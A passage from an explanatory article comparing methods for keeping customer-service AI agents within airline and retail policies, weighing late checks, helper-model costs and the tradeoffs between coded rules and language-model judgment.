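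A late check also wastes the customer's time. In the tablet case, the agent offered to refund the Mastercard, asked the customer to confirm, and only then found that it couldn't. The customer called this "ridiculous" before accepting the gift card. Earlier guidance might have avoided this exchange, but PolicyGuide's second model costs about $0.40 per conversation, and Uddin and colleagues found that IRMA's helper models raised token use by 53%.

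Some rules are also hard to turn into code. The airline lets economy passengers cancel if their insurance covers the reason, but LedgerAgent's cancellation check apparently tests only whether they have insurance, so it would let an insured customer who had changed her mind cancel. The check's message in the cancellation case also included a suggestion to add insurance "if eligible", which the airline doesn't allow after booking. The agent ignored the suggestion, but a weaker agent might have followed it.

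A language model can judge a customer's reason, as PolicyGuide's second model does, but it may judge the same reason differently another time. Code applies a rule the same way every time, which is a drawback when the rule is ambiguous. A developer who codes the compensation clause has to decide whether customers must change or cancel their booking before receiving compensation. If the airline meant the opposite, the program will get every case that depends on this choice wrong.
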